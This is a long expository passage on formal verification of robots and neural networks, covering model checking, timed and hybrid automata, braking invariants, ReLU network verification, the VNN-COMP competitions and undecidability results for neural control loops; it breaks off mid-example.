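A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach. It begins with the starting states, works out all possible next states, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a forbidden state, it outputs the steps that led there. If it finds none, the safety property holds. To check liveness, it searches for cycles, because in a finite model a robot can wait forever only if there is a reachable cycle of states in which it waits and never crosses. Both searches always finish, so safety and liveness are both decidable for finite models.

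The number of states can still be too large. Suppose the model records a robot's position in a 20-metre passage to the centimetre (2,000 values), its speed from 0 to 2 m/s in steps of 1 cm/s (201 values), its battery level in per cent (101 values) and one of five modes. The model then has about 203 million states, which a computer can handle. But each additional yes-or-no variable, such as whether the robot carries a load, doubles the number, so ten more raise it to about 208 billion.

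Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, point out that theorem proving avoids this explosion because a step-by-step argument does not have to list the states. They saw model checking as having an advantage of its own, since it could work directly on a program's code. The 2026 proofs about machine code have removed much of that advantage.

Tools can also search a large set of states without listing them. An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, uses one to check the flight rules of a single drone. The model has eight modes, such as take-off, flight and obstacle avoidance, plus a battery level and a position on a three-dimensional grid. Unusually, the solver also searches over the surroundings,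 looking for any permitted arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones in which the drone breaks a rule or fails to land at its destination in time.

This covers far more cases than a simulation could. For obstacles placed away from the drone's usual route, the published ranges allow 31 × 31 positions and 27 sizes, so four such obstacles can be arranged in about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ ways. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, the solver proved that no violation was possible in any of 3,643 queries of this kind. It found a violation in all 3,526 queries that put obstacles on or near the route. On the largest grid, with 125 cells in each direction, the slowest completed query took about 16 seconds.

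The guarantee covers at most four obstacles and four no-fly zones, all stationary, and each proof covers a limited number of steps, 30 in one example. Ul Ain and colleagues also check for collisions only at grid points and leave speed out of the model, so a drone that needs three cells to brake would pass the same check as one that can stop immediately. They chose this model so that they could check the flight rules before anyone selects a particular drone, but someone still has to verify the motion.

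### Clocks

Time is the simplest continuous quantity to add. For example, the gate might cancel a robot's permission if the robot has not entered within 3 seconds. A *timed automaton* is a finite-state model with clocks that all run at the same rate. A step may reset a clock to zero, or may be allowed only when a clock's value is in a certain range, such as "less than 3". Since a clock can show any real number, the model has infinitely many states.

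In the early 1990s Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that a finite number of cases is still enough. If the model compares a clock only with whole numbers up to 3, it makes no difference whether the clock shows 1.2 or 1.7. Only eight cases matter: exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3, the three gaps between them, and anything above 3.

With two clocks, it also matters which will reach its next whole number first. If the first shows 1.2 and the second 0.7, the second will reach 1 before the first reaches 2. If they show 1.7 and 0.2, the first will reach 2 before the second reaches 1, and different steps may become possible. Alur and Dill therefore put two states in the same *region* if they have the same mode, the same whole-number parts, the same clocks at exact whole numbers and the same order of fractional parts. Once a clock has passed the largest number that the model compares it with, its exact value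 no longer matters. All states in a region can take the same steps and go on to the same regions, so a model checker can explore regions instead of states, which makes reachability decidable.

The number of regions grows quickly. For ten clocks that the model compares with numbers up to 10, Alur and Dill's formula gives an upper limit of about 10²³ per mode. Practical tools often work with far fewer because they merge many regions. Luckcuck and colleagues list several robotics studies that used timed automata, including one on small wheeled robots that stood in for a goods-transport system.

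### Continuous motion

A *hybrid automaton* combines discrete modes with continuous motion. In each mode, differential equations or limits on rates describe how the variables change. Conditions determine how long the system may stay in a mode and when it may switch. A switch can also set variables to new values. For the warehouse robot, the modes could be driving, reacting, braking and stopped. In braking mode, the speed falls at 1 m/s², and the distance to the obstacle shrinks at a rate equal to the speed.

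Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya found in 1995 where decidability ends for a large family of these models. In a *rectangular* automaton, each mode gives every variable a fixed range of rates, such as 0.9 to 1.1 units per second, and the conditions compare variables only with constants. The automaton is *initialised* if every switch that changes a variable's range of rates also gives that variable a new value from a fixed range, regardless of its old value. Reachability is decidable for initialised rectangular automata.

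The proof turns such a model into a timed automaton. A variable that rises from 0 to 6 at rate 2 behaves like a clock that runs from 0 to 3. If the rate can be anywhere in a range, two variables can track the lowest and highest possible values. The model discards a variable's old value when its rate changes, so the new scale causes no conflict.

Without that last condition, the problem is undecidable even for a model in which all variables are clocks except one, which keeps its value when it switches between two rates. Such a model can simulate a two-counter machine. A clock *x* represents a counter that holds *n* if it equals 1/2ⁿ at the start of each second. To subtract 1 from a counter that holds 3, *x* starts at 1/8 and reaches 1 after 7/8 of a second. The special variable then starts from 0 and rises at rate 2 for the remaining 1/8 of a second, which takes it to 1/4. It then continues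 at rate 1, like an ordinary clock. The value has doubled, so the counter now holds 2. To add 1, the model allows any new value and uses the same doubling method to check that twice this value equals the old one. If the special variable had to be reset when its rate changed, the 1/4 would be lost.

The charge in a robot's battery is a variable of this kind. It drains slowly while the robot waits and faster while it drives, and it carries over when the robot switches between the two. It would satisfy the condition only if it were reset at each switch, for example by replacing the battery. The braking robot is not even rectangular, because the rate at which its position changes depends on its speed. The decidability result therefore covers neither robot, although special methods may still verify both.

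### A loop without branches

One might hope that a controller without modes or decisions would be easy to verify. Suppose a program calculates each new number from the previous few by a fixed formula, for example:

*u*ₙ₊₂ = 2*u*ₙ₊₁ − 3*u*ₙ

Starting with 1 and 1, the rule *u*ₙ₊₂ = 2*u*ₙ₊₁ − 3*u*ₙ produces 1, 1, −1, −5, −7, 1, 23, 43, 17, −95 and so on. It never produces 0, because 0 is even and every number in the sequence is odd. The first two are odd, and whenever two successive numbers are odd, 2*u*ₙ₊₁ is even and 3*u*ₙ is odd, so the next number is odd too. Calculating more numbers would not settle whether 0 appears, because they keep changing sign in ever larger swings.

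The *Skolem problem* is to find an algorithm that answers this question for every such formula, called a linear recurrence. According to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026), the problem is equivalent to deciding whether a simple kind of loop ever stops. Each pass of the loop only adds whole-number variables and multiplies them by constants, then checks one linear condition.

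Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, whereas the halting problem is known to be undecidable. In *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026) report that the problem is decidable if each number depends on at most four earlier ones, but that the case of five is open. They also give a specific recurrence, using six earlier numbers, for which they cannot find the answer. Some algorithms would work if certain unproved conjectures in number theory were true. In November 2026, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* described the general problem as open.

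A robot's engineer is more likely to ask whether a quantity, such as the distance to a wall, ever becomes negative. This is the Positivity problem, and it is at least as hard as the Skolem problem. If every *u*ₙ is a whole number, then *u*ₙ² − 1 is negative exactly when *u*ₙ is 0. The numbers *u*ₙ² − 1 also follow a linear recurrence, so an algorithm for Positivity would also solve the Skolem problem. Bacik and colleagues explain that Positivity is decidable for recurrences that use up to five earlier numbers, and that an algorithm for six would require substantial new results in number theory.

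A system is globally asymptotically stable if it settles at its resting point from every starting state and stays close to it after any small disturbance. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide this for all systems that move continuously without switching and whose equations consist of terms of degree three, such as *x*³ or *x*²*y*. The proof needs a very large number of variables. The question is decidable for one or two variables and open for three.

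### Answers up to a tolerance

The two-counter construction needs unrealistic precision. Representing a counter that holds 50 requires distinguishing a clock value of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds from a value half that size. No robot's behaviour should depend on such a difference, so a verification method may be allowed to ignore it.

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke made this idea precise in 2012. The user chooses a tolerance δ, and their algorithm either proves that no violation is possible or reports that one would be possible if every condition were relaxed by δ. The second result may indicate a real violation or only a near miss. The method handles functions such as sines and exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations, and it always finishes if every variable has a bounded range. For a hybrid automaton, the user must also limit the length of the run and the number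 of switches.

A solver divides the possible values into boxes. Using arithmetic on ranges of numbers, it discards the boxes that it can show contain no violation. It splits the others into smaller boxes until none are left or one is so small that the remaining uncertainty is within δ.

A robot that moves at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 1 m/s² travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 2.0 metres while braking, or 2.4 metres in total. Suppose δ is 1 centimetre and applies to the gap between the robot and the obstacle. If the obstacle is 2.5 metres away, the robot stops 10 centimetres short and the algorithm must answer that a collision is impossible. If the obstacle is 2.405 metres away, the gap is only 5 millimetres and either answer is allowed. Answering that a collision is possible would be a false alarm about the model, but a useful one, because nobody should rely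 on a 5-millimetre gap in a real warehouse.

### Calculating reachable sets

Another approach is to over-approximate the robot's motion, one short interval at a time, and check that the over-approximation never touches the obstacle.

A crude version for the braking robot assumes that during each interval it keeps the speed it had at the beginning. This overestimates the distance, so it is sound. With intervals of half a second, the speeds are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s, and the estimated braking distance is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5 metres. Adding 0.4 metres for the reaction gives 2.9 metres. With intervals of a tenth of a second, the estimate for braking falls to 2.1 metres and the total to 2.5. If the obstacle is 2.6 metres away, the coarse calculation is inconclusive, but the finer one, which takes five times as many steps, proves that the robot stops in time.

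Real tools use much better approximations and follow many variables at once, including uncertain starting positions and braking rates. Their errors can still build up until the calculated set touches an obstacle that the robot could never hit. The calculation also usually covers a limited time, which is enough to show that a robot stops but not that it will operate safely for years. One study that Luckcuck and colleagues list applied reachability analysis to a short emergency in which a wrong-way driver approaches two automated cars on a three-lane road.

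### An invariant for braking

An invariant can cover unlimited time. For the braking robot, let *d* be the distance to a stationary obstacle in metres, *v* the speed in m/s and *r* the reaction time that remains before the brakes act, in seconds. With braking at 1 m/s², the invariant is:

*d* > *vr* + *v*²/2

The right-hand side is the distance that the robot still needs in order to stop. As with the gate, the requirement itself, *d* > 0, is too weak: a robot 10 centimetres from a wall at 2 m/s satisfies it and then crashes. To prove the invariant, we check the start and each part of the motion:

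- **Start:** The robot detects the obstacle at more than 2.4 metres. With *v* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4.
- **Reacting:** The speed stays constant. Each second, *d* would fall by *v* metres and *r* by one second, so *vr* also falls at rate *v*. Both sides decrease equally.
- **Switching to the brakes:** This happens when *r* reaches 0. No distance or speed changes at that moment.
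- **Braking:** *d* falls at rate *v*. Since the speed falls at 1 m/s², *v*²/2 falls at rate *v* × 1 = *v*. Both sides again decrease equally.
- **Stopped:** Nothing changes any more.

The right-hand side is never negative, so *d* is always greater than 0. With an obstacle at 2.5 metres, the robot keeps a margin of 0.1 metres throughout:

| Time after detection | Speed | Distance left | Distance needed |
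|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.2 s | 2 m/s | 2.1 m | 2.0 m |
| 1.2 s | 1 m/s | 0.6 m | 0.5 m |
| 2.2 s | 0 m/s | 0.1 m | 0 m |

The check also shows where the proof uses each assumption. On the wet floor, *v*²/2 falls at only *v*/2 while *d* still falls at *v*, so the braking step fails. If the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s², the margin grows and the proof still holds. If the scanner checks for obstacles only every tenth of a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before detecting one, so the scanner needs a range of at least 2.6 metres.

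### Finding and checking invariants by computer

In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced a form of this argument that computers can search for. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that is negative in every starting state, zero or positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. The function therefore stays negative, so the system can never become unsafe. For the braking robot, *vr* + *v*²/2 − *d* is a barrier certificate because it is negative at the start, zero or positive whenever *d* is zero or less, and constant until the robot stops.

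If the equations of motion are polynomials, a program can look for a polynomial certificate up to a chosen degree. It searches for coefficients that make the expression in each condition a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Optimisation software can do this efficiently for small systems. If it finds nothing, the system may be unsafe or may need a more complicated certificate. Researchers also train neural networks to serve as certificates, and must then verify them.

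*Differential dynamic logic*, developed by André Platzer, can express the whole proof, including the controller's decisions. Its programs contain ordinary instructions as well as differential equations. Writing [*program*] P means that P holds after every possible run of the program. For the braking phase, the theorem is:

*v* ≥ 0 ∧ *d* > *v*²/2 → [*d*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = −1 & *v* ≥ 0] *d* > 0

The formula means that if the robot is not moving backwards and has more than its braking distance left, it will not have reached the obstacle, however long it brakes. The dash marks a rate of change, and "& *v* ≥ 0" ends the braking when the robot stops. The logic's rules let a proof compare rates of change, as we did above, without solving the equations. This is valuable because most differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula.

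Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan showed in 2018 that an algorithm can decide whether a proposed condition is an invariant of the motion if the condition and the equations consist of polynomials. Finding a suitable condition is harder, and for complicated systems a person often has to suggest one. Farrell and colleagues mention that engineers have used KeYmaera, a prover for this logic, on the navigation of ground robots. Engineers have also used a related version on control algorithms for surgical robots.

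### A proof about a humanoid's balance

A walking humanoid has much more complicated motion, and it must track which way is up so that it can detect a fall quickly. An accelerometer alone is not enough, because it measures gravity and the robot's own acceleration together. A method published in 2023 therefore combines it with a gyroscope and a speed sensor to estimate the robot's tilt. In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) checked part of the mathematics behind this method by computer.

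Affeldt and colleagues analyzed how the error of the estimate changes over time using a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that is zero when there is no error, positive otherwise, and never increases. They used it to prove that an error that starts close to zero stays close to zero. They also proved that, from every physically meaningful starting point, the error settles either at zero or at a value corresponding to an estimate that is exactly upside down.

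They have not yet proved that the estimate avoids the upside-down value from almost all starting points, or established how fast it becomes accurate. But the two results together imply that if the initial error is small enough, it stays too small to reach the upside-down value and must settle at zero.

Much of the work by Affeldt and colleagues went into mathematical foundations, including a Rocq proof that the differential equations have exactly one solution for each starting state. An earlier Rocq proof about balancing a pendulum had to assume this theorem. Their result still assumes that sensor readings are exact, and it does not cover the program that carries out the calculation on the robot.

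## Verifying a trained network on its own

In the warehouse, a trained neural network chooses each robot's speed, so the operator needs proofs about learned functions as well as hand-written ones. The simplest case is a frozen network that runs once, outside the robot's control loop. For a large family of networks, questions about a single run are decidable, and tools can now settle many of them within minutes.

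### ReLU networks

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a ReLU network that finds the larger of two numbers *a* and *b*:

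ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b*) − ReLU(−*b*)

For 3 and 2, this is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. A second network also has three ReLUs, but its weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13, look more like the result of training. It outputs 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to find the larger number with a small error. But for −3 and −2 it outputs 0.07. Its last layer adds 0.07 to positive multiples of ReLU values, so the output is never lower than that, and the network is wrong whenever both numbers are negative. A person can work this out by hand for a network this small, but not for one with thousands of ReLUs.

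### The input-output question

The basic question in verifying a network is whether any input in a given region produces an output in a prohibited region. For a robot, the question might be whether the network ever commands more than 1 m/s when an obstacle is less than 2 metres away and the current speed is at most 2 m/s. If it never does, the network meets the requirement for every input in that region.

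An algorithm can always find the answer if linear inequalities describe both regions. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the whole network is a linear formula. The problem is then a linear program, the task of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which computers can solve efficiently. The algorithm can therefore try every combination of states. There are about a million combinations for 20 ReLUs, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

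Bollig proves that much richer requirements are also decidable for ReLU networks. One is that two networks make the same choice for every input in a region. A company could check this before replacing a large network with a smaller one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues stated that the input-output question is NP-complete. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and closed them. The first half must show that every "yes" answer has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate, but didn't rule out that every suitable input has an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and which a computer can check by solving a single linear program.

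### How ReLUs encode yes-or-no choices

The second half has to show that the question is as hard as any problem in NP. It does so by turning a puzzle about yes-or-no choices into a network. Suppose a dispatcher has to decide which of four robots A, B, C and D to send out, under three conditions:

1. A is out, B is out or C is out.
2. A is in, B is out or C is in.
3. B is in, C is out or D is out.

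The network has one input per robot, which is 1 for "out" and 0 for "in". For "in", the construction uses 1 − *x*, which swaps 0 and 1. For "at least one of three", it uses 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*), which is 0 if all three values are 0 and otherwise 1. The network outputs the sum of the results for the three conditions. If the dispatcher sends out B and D, all three conditions hold and the output is 3. If every robot stays in, the first condition fails and the output is 2. The network can therefore output 3 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This puzzle can be solved by hand, but the general problem, with any number of robots and conditions, is NP-complete.

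The network must also reject inputs such as 0.5, which mean neither "in" nor "out". Katz and colleagues tested each input with ReLU(ε − *x*) + ReLU(*x* + ε − 1), where ε is a small number, and accepted results between 0 and ε. For ε = 0.1 and *x* = 0.5, both terms are 0, so the input passes. This ruins the construction: if every input is 0.5, the three values in each condition add up to 1.5, so every condition seems to hold, even in a puzzle with no solution. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with

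ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) − ½

which is 0 only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1.

They also proved that the question stays NP-hard for networks with one layer of ReLUs and a single output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three different values. Using a shallow network or coarse weights therefore doesn't remove the difficulty in general. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a network trained to choose speeds may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle.

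### Bound propagation

Practical tools avoid going through the combinations where possible. They calculate bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, which gives an over-approximation of the outputs.

Suppose a robot drives through the passage at 2 − *y* metres per second, so that it slows down when it is off-centre. A tiny network calculates *y* from the robot's sideways position *x*, which is between −1 and 1 metre from the centre line:

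*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The operator wants a proof that *y* is at most 1.5. If the bound holds, a robot that follows this command always moves at 0.5 m/s or more, so it crosses a 20-metre passage within 40 seconds.

The simplest method computes an interval for each neuron. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) are each between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum, *y*, between 0 and 2. This is correct but inconclusive, because a robot with *y* = 2 would stand still in the passage. The true maximum is 1, since *y* is the distance from the centre line. The interval for *y* is too wide because the method doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same *x*, which means they can't both be 1.

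Better tools use linear limits, which depend on *x*. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (1 + *x*)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two limits cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the requirement.

Linear limits are not always exact either. For ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − ½) with *x* in the same range, the best linear upper limit is 0.75, but the true maximum is 0.5.

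### Branch and bound

If the limits are inconclusive, the tool splits the problem and tries again on each part. In the passage example, splitting on the sign of *x* is enough, even with plain intervals. If *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most 1 and ReLU(−*x*) is 0, so *y* is at most 1. The same limit holds for the other half, which proves *y* ≤ 1.5. The same split also lowers the linear limit in the second example to 0.5.

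A tool can split the range of an input or split on the state of a ReLU inside the network. It drops a part once the limits prove that the requirement holds there, stops if it finds an input that violates the requirement, and otherwise splits further. If it keeps splitting on ReLUs, it always finishes, because a part in which every ReLU has a fixed state can be checked with a linear program. In the worst case it has to check every combination of ReLU states, but within a small region many ReLUs never change state, so the tool does not have to split on them.

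### What the tools can solve

An annual competition tests how well tools can verify trained networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, or sets of problems, and 9 extended ones that fewer teams had voted for. Each problem consisted of a network, a requirement to check and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. Teams gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

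A tool called α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228. The best tools now all tend to combine linear limits with branch and bound on graphics processors. These are some of the winner's results from both tracks:

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Cases | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
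| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| A large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Medium-sized image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Networks altered to be harder to verify | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to 3,000 | 220 | 77.7% |

The aircraft networks are the most similar to a robot's speed controller, because their five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. When researchers first verified these networks, some cases took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 cases, each in less than two minutes.

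Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The network with 138 million parameters was solvable partly because in some of its cases only a single pixel could change. The altered networks in the last row compute the same functions as the originals, but fewer of their ReLUs stay in one state. The winner solved 78% of these cases and the next best tool only 35%. Networks that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so an operator has reason to ask for networks designed with verification in mind.

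In the regular track, α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 of 2,699 cases, and all 124 it left unanswered involved image classifiers. These figures do not measure how often networks are safe, because an answer can be either a proof that the property holds or a violation of it, and for several benchmarks the designers had removed cases that were too easy.

Some answers were wrong. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, SobolBox gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers, NeuralSAT gave five and CORA gave two. SobolBox mainly tests sampled inputs, and its developer calls its "safe" verdicts unsound. NeuralSAT and CORA are meant to produce proofs, so their errors are more worrying, though much rarer.

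The 2026 competition reused the vision transformers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists at least a dozen of these cases that one tool reported as safe in under two seconds each. No other tool gave an answer for them, so the results are unconfirmed, but they suggest rapid progress on transformers.

### Inputs of unlimited length

All these networks take a fixed number of inputs. A robot might also have to read sequences of any length, such as messages from other robots. Language models do this with transformers, which calculate how relevant the other positions are to each position and combine their information, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Because the sequences can be any length, verification has to cover infinitely many of them.

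*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, which reads a whole sequence and accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one sequence. A safety question can have the same form, such as whether there is a sequence of messages without a permission after which the encoder lets the robot enter. The problem is undecidable for a class of encoders that use exact position numbers and, at each step, take information only from the positions with the highest relevance. It remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

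Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, found much the same for a rival design, the state space model, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. At each step, it multiplies the old memory by factors and adds a contribution from the new symbol.

The proof uses two-counter machines, so the dispatcher with two unlimited parking bays can illustrate it. The model reads a log of what the dispatcher supposedly did. In its memory, it keeps a count of the robots each bay should hold, adding 1 when a robot enters and subtracting 1 when one leaves. Small ReLU networks check every entry in the log against the dispatcher's program. The model accepts only a correct log that ends with the dispatcher finishing. Deciding whether it accepts at least one log therefore means deciding whether the dispatcher ever finishes,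 which is undecidable.

Two restrictions make the problem decidable again. If sequences have a maximum length, an algorithm can try them all. If every number is stored in a fixed number of bits, a state space model has finitely many memory states, and a transformer's position codes must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues used this repetition to show that the problem is decidable for the classes of transformers they examined.

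The problem remains computationally hard under both restrictions. The complexity class NEXPTIME is like NP, except that its certificates may be exponentially long, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

| Restriction | Transformer encoders | State space models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Maximum length, cost relative to that length | NP-complete | NP-complete |
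| Maximum length, cost relative to its number of digits | NEXPTIME-complete | Between PSPACE-hard and NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits | In NEXPTIME if position codes repeat regularly; NEXPTIME-hard if they are arbitrary | PSPACE-complete |

The right-hand column applies to models whose memory factors may depend on the current symbol. Alsmann and Lange have so far proved only weaker lower bounds on the computation verification requires for models with constant factors.

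The second and third rows describe the same task. A limit of 1,000 symbols takes only ten binary digits to write down, so an amount of computation that looks moderate relative to the limit is enormous relative to the number of digits.

Robots can reject messages above a certain length, so undecidability does not apply to them directly. A cap of, say, 50 symbols also makes the search far smaller. Existing tools for transformers are incomplete, and the theorems do not rule out incomplete tools. Graph neural networks, which can take a fleet and its connections as input, raise a similar problem with fleet size.

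### Proofs about sampled images

Nobody can define mathematically which images show a person, so proofs about image networks usually cover small neighbourhoods around sampled images. A typical requirement, called local robustness, is that the network's classification stays the same if each colour value changes by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

A proof of local robustness does not cover images outside those neighbourhoods. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses 100 selected images for each of two networks. These networks classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. A network can therefore be provably robust around many of the selected images and still misclassify a large share of other images.

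Another benchmark from Kaulen and colleagues, on networks that recognise objects indoors while a robot's camera moves slightly, is closer to the warehouse. The winning tool resolved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards. A robot at 2 m/s travels that far in five millionths of a second. Each proof would cover 0.02 millimetres of travel, so one metre towards a single, unchanging scene would take 50,000 proofs.

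Verification can cover more images if a second network generates them. In one benchmark, a generator uses a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings to produce a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. A tool can treat the two as a single network with five inputs and check whether the estimate is close enough for every input in a range. Three tools resolved all 21 cases, proving nine and finding violations in twelve. The proofs cover infinitely many images, but only those the generator can produce, so they do not apply to fog if it never generates foggy images.

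The operator can avoid this problem for the speed controller by feeding it distances and speeds instead of images. A proof can then cover the controller's whole working range, but the accuracy of the measured distance remains an assumption.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The theorems about ReLU networks concern exact real numbers, whereas a robot's processor rounds after almost every step. Take the formula

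ReLU(*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the code that runs on the robot. For example, a network could add 100,000,000 to an input *x* between −1 and 1, then subtract 100,000,000 again. In exact arithmetic, the output is *x*. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the processor rounds the sum to 100,000,000 and the output is always 0. If *x* = 1 means "obstacle ahead", the proof can correctly show that the network reports the obstacle even though the code never reports it.

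Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so their rounding errors are usually small, but even small errors matter when an output is close to the permitted limit. Different processors may also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that made a network violate its requirement on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier competitions.

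The organisers therefore scored the results twice. The strict rule accepted a violation only if it also occurred on their machine, while the second rule allowed a difference of one millionth. The number of wrong or unsupported answers in the regular track was higher under the second rule than under the strict one, rising from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for a tool called NNV and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

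The whole increase for NeuralSAT and CORA came from a benchmark of 50 cases, each with a violation hidden by its designers. Between them, the two tools wrongly declared 30 of these cases safe. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but its own team had designed the benchmark.

A safety margin can allow for rounding. If the operator needs *y* ≤ 1.5, the tool can prove *y* ≤ 1.49, and a separate calculation can show that rounding never adds more than 0.01. A tool can also account for rounding when it calculates its limits, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does. Neither precaution protects against a bug in the verifier, so the organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Rocq did for the software proofs of 2026.

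## Verifying a network that steers a robot

Once a network steers a robot, its output changes its next input. Take a small network that sets a robot's speed *v* in m/s from its distance *d* in metres to an obstacle:

*v* = ReLU(*d* − 1) − ReLU(*d* − 3)

The network commands 2 m/s when the robot is more than 3 metres from the obstacle, slows it down as it gets closer, and stops it at 1 metre. Suppose the robot receives a new command every half second, reaches the commanded speed *v* at once and holds it until the next command. Each command then changes the distance from *d* to *d* − *v*/2. A robot that starts 3 metres away is at 2 metres after one command, then at 1.5, 1.25 and so on, approaching 1 metre without reaching it.

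For a fixed number of decisions, this is still the input-output question about a single network. For ten decisions, ten copies of the network, joined by the formula for the distance, form one longer ReLU network, and an algorithm can check whether this longer network ever outputs a distance of 0 or less. This method doesn't work when the number of decisions has no limit.

### A loop that can run any program

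*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) divides such a loop into a network and a *plant*, the thing the network controls. In each round, the network computes a control input from the current state, and the plant computes the next state from that state and the control input. The question is whether the loop can get from a given set of starting states to a given set of target states, such as collisions, in any number of rounds.

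The question is undecidable even without complicated physics. Schilling and Zimmermann showed this using the simplest possible plant, whose next state is just the control input. An example would be a drone that always flies exactly to the point its network outputs.

The proof builds a network that simulates a two-counter machine. The machine's state consists of three whole numbers, the current program line *p* and the two counters *c*₀ and *c*₁. The network computes the next state from the current one, so each round of the loop carries out one instruction. Deciding whether *p* ever reaches the line marked "stop" is therefore the halting problem for two-counter machines.

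The network has to carry out a different instruction on each line, although it can only form weighted sums and apply ReLU. It needs a test that gives 1 on line *k* and 0 on every other line:

ReLU(*p* − *k* + 1) − 2 ReLU(*p* − *k*) + ReLU(*p* − *k* − 1)

| Current line *p* | First term | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* − 1 or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
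| *k* + 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* + 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

If *p* is *m* lines past *k*, the sum is (*m* + 1) − 2*m* + (*m* − 1) = 0. The test would give ½ if *p* were halfway between two lines, but *p* never is, because the loop starts with whole numbers and all the weights are whole numbers.

Here is a program with three lines:

| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Add 1 to counter 1 |
| 1 | If counter 0 is zero, jump to line 0, otherwise go on |
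| 2 | Stop |

Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the tests for lines 0 and 1. The following network runs the program, with a dash marking the new values:

- *p*′ = *p* + *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 2 ReLU(*a*₁ − *c*₀)
- *c*₀′ = *c*₀
- *c*₁′ = *c*₁ + *a*₀

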